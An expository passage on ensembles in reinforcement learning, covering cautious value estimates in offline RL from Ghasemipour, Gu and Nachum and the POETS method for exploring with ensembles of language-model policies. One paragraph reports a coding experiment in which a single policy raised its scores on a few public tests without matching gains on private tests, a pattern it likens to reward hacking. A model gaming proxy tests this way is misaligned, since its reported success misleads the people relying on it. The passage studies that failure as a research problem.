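Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022), in *Why So Pessimistic?*, trained an ensemble of value networks $Q_i$ and had the policy maximize a cautious estimate:

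$$Q_{\text{cautious}}(s,a)=\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s,a)+\beta\,\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a),\qquad \beta\le 0$$

They mostly used β = −4 or −8, so the size of the disagreement strongly affects what the policy does. Each network learns from its own estimate of what happens next. If an action yields reward *r* and leads to state *s′*, where the policy would choose *a′*, network *i* learns the target

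$$y_i=r+\gamma\,Q_i(s',a')$$

where γ makes later rewards count for less. Many earlier methods instead computed one cautious target and gave it to every network.

Separate targets matter because uncertainty about a later state should also affect the states that lead to it. The researchers illustrated this with a point that moves along a line from −1 to 1, after removing all data between −0.33 and 0.33. The policy always moves right, so its value should be uncertain in the gap and also to the left of it, because from there the point still has to cross the gap. Networks with separate targets disagreed in both places, while networks with a shared target disagreed only in the gap. This use of an ensemble therefore depends on each member keeping its own value estimates from one state to the next.

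A shared target can turn the penalty into a bonus. A network's estimate for one input is roughly a weighted sum of what it learned on other inputs, and some of the weights can be negative. Suppose two weights are 0.5 and −0.8, and the members' estimates at both inputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. With a shared target, the weights apply to the standard deviations, so the penalty is 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3, and subtracting it raises the estimate. With separate targets, each member combines its own values first, and the penalty is the standard deviation of the results, √(0.25 + 0.64), or 0.94. A standard deviation can't be negative, so this penalty never becomes a bonus. In 221 of 1,000 random simulations, the shared target produced a bonus for at least one input.

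The researchers then replaced the separate networks with three cheap ensembles (output heads on one trunk, MIMO, and BatchEnsemble), which kept separate targets but shared weights. The tasks came from D4RL, a standard collection. In some, a simulated robot learns to run or hop from recordings that mostly show similar behavior. In others, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, using recordings of walks along arbitrary paths. It gets a reward only at the goal, so it must combine parts of different walks.

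Ghasemipour and colleagues list the full scores in a 2021 workshop version of the study. The table below gives averages over six running and hopping tasks and over the two largest mazes. The full ensemble had 64 members, and the MIMO row shows the better of two versions.

| Value networks | Running and hopping | Largest mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 63.4 | 66.8 |
| Heads on one trunk | 56.7 | 30.5 |
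| MIMO | 41.5 | 23.3 |
| BatchEnsemble | 30.8 | 0.0 |
| One network | 45.9 | 20.8 |

Heads sharing one trunk scored fairly close to the full ensemble on the easier tasks but less than half as high on the mazes. BatchEnsemble never solved the large mazes. The single network scored slightly lower than the heads and MIMO there, but its results were noisy, so the difference may not be meaningful.

The ranking of the cheap methods is not stable. In the 2022 version, with four members each, BatchEnsemble did best of the three on the running and hopping tasks. All three were still unreliable on the mazes, where they failed with most settings, whether they had four members or 64. Separate networks did much better there, averaging 52.5 on the two largest mazes with four members and 72.0 with 64, according to the scores published by Ghasemipour and colleagues.

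The designs that share weights trained much faster than separate networks when the ensemble was large. Training with 64 separate networks ran at 11% of the speed of training with one, compared with 88% for 64 heads, 61% for MIMO and 29% for BatchEnsemble.

These scores are strong evidence that the cheap ensembles were poor substitutes on the mazes, but lost disagreement may not be the only reason. In the workshop results, BatchEnsemble and MIMO also did worse than a single network on the easier tasks, so sharing weights may also have made the value estimates worse. Measuring how much each ensemble's members disagree on actions missing from the data would help separate the two explanations.

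### POETS: disagreement as a guide to exploration

Disagreement is also useful when a policy can try new actions and observe the real reward. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) trains an ensemble of language-model policies and picks one at random to write each response. The ensemble therefore tries responses that only some members favor, and the observed reward shows which members were right. The method is an approximate form of Thompson sampling, a standard strategy for balancing exploration with the use of existing knowledge. It can correct errors that some members avoid, but if every member underrates a good response, the ensemble may never try it.

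POETS needs no separate reward model, because a policy trained to stay close to a reference model implies one:

$$r_\pi(a)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}+\text{constant}$$

Here π(*a*) is the probability that the policy gives to response *a*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ is the reference model's probability, and β (a positive number, unrelated to the β for value networks) sets how strongly the policy is kept close to the reference. If one policy doubles the probability of a response relative to the reference model and another halves it, their implied rewards differ by β ln 4, ignoring each policy's own constant. The variance of these implied rewards, measured relative to a group of responses, estimates the ensemble's uncertainty.

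All members share one language model, which continues to train. Each member has its own LoRA adapter, usually of rank 128, on the output layer only. To make the members differ, the program gives every new response a random integer weight for each member, drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, so that, as in bagging, some responses have no effect on a member and others count more than once. The adapters also train at a higher learning rate than the shared model.

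With 16 members and an 8-billion-parameter model, POETS took 7.7% more time and used 16.8% more memory than a single policy. Performance did not noticeably improve beyond eight members.

Both the resampling and the rank of the adapters affected diversity, measured as the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the members' predictions. Giving all members the same weights reduced diversity. Raising the rank from 16 to 256 steadily increased it, and the runs with ranks of 128 and 256 also found better solutions. The best runs reached almost the maximum possible divergence after 5% of training, then slowly converged. The divergence also depends on the adapters' learning rate.

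Menet and colleagues also tested error detection directly. On three drug-design tasks, they compared the variance of the implied rewards with the squared error of their average. The correlations were 0.47, 0.50 and 0.47. A perfect correlation is not possible here, because even a correct variance predicts only the typical size of an error. If each error is normally distributed with the predicted variance *v*, the correlation is

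$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{3\,\mathrm{Var}(v)+2\,\mathbb{E}[v]^2}}\le\frac{1}{\sqrt3}\approx0.577$$

The members' disagreement was thus a good indicator of which estimates were wrong, at least on responses the policies themselves had produced. Menet and colleagues call the ensemble well calibrated, but the correlation can't show that, because it would be the same if every variance were ten times too small. The test also did not include separately trained policies, and the researchers acknowledge that sharing the model may make the uncertainty estimates worse than a standard ensemble's.

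One POETS experiment resembles reward hacking. A policy learned to write programs, with its reward based on about 2.65 public tests per problem, while about 37 private tests per problem measured whether the programs worked. POETS's gains on the public tests carried over to the private ones, whereas a single policy with the same kind of extra adapter improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones.

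In another task, the models wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. On the kind of problem they had trained on, POETS and the single policy did about equally well: POETS used 1.02% more bins than the reference number, and the single policy used 1.05% more. On larger problems that they had not seen, the excess was 0.71% for POETS and 1.01% for the single policy. In a task of designing quantum circuits, a single policy did not match POETS even when the researchers tried to keep it varied by rewarding randomness directly or tying it more strongly to the reference model. General randomness is therefore unlikely to explain POETS's advantage in exploration.
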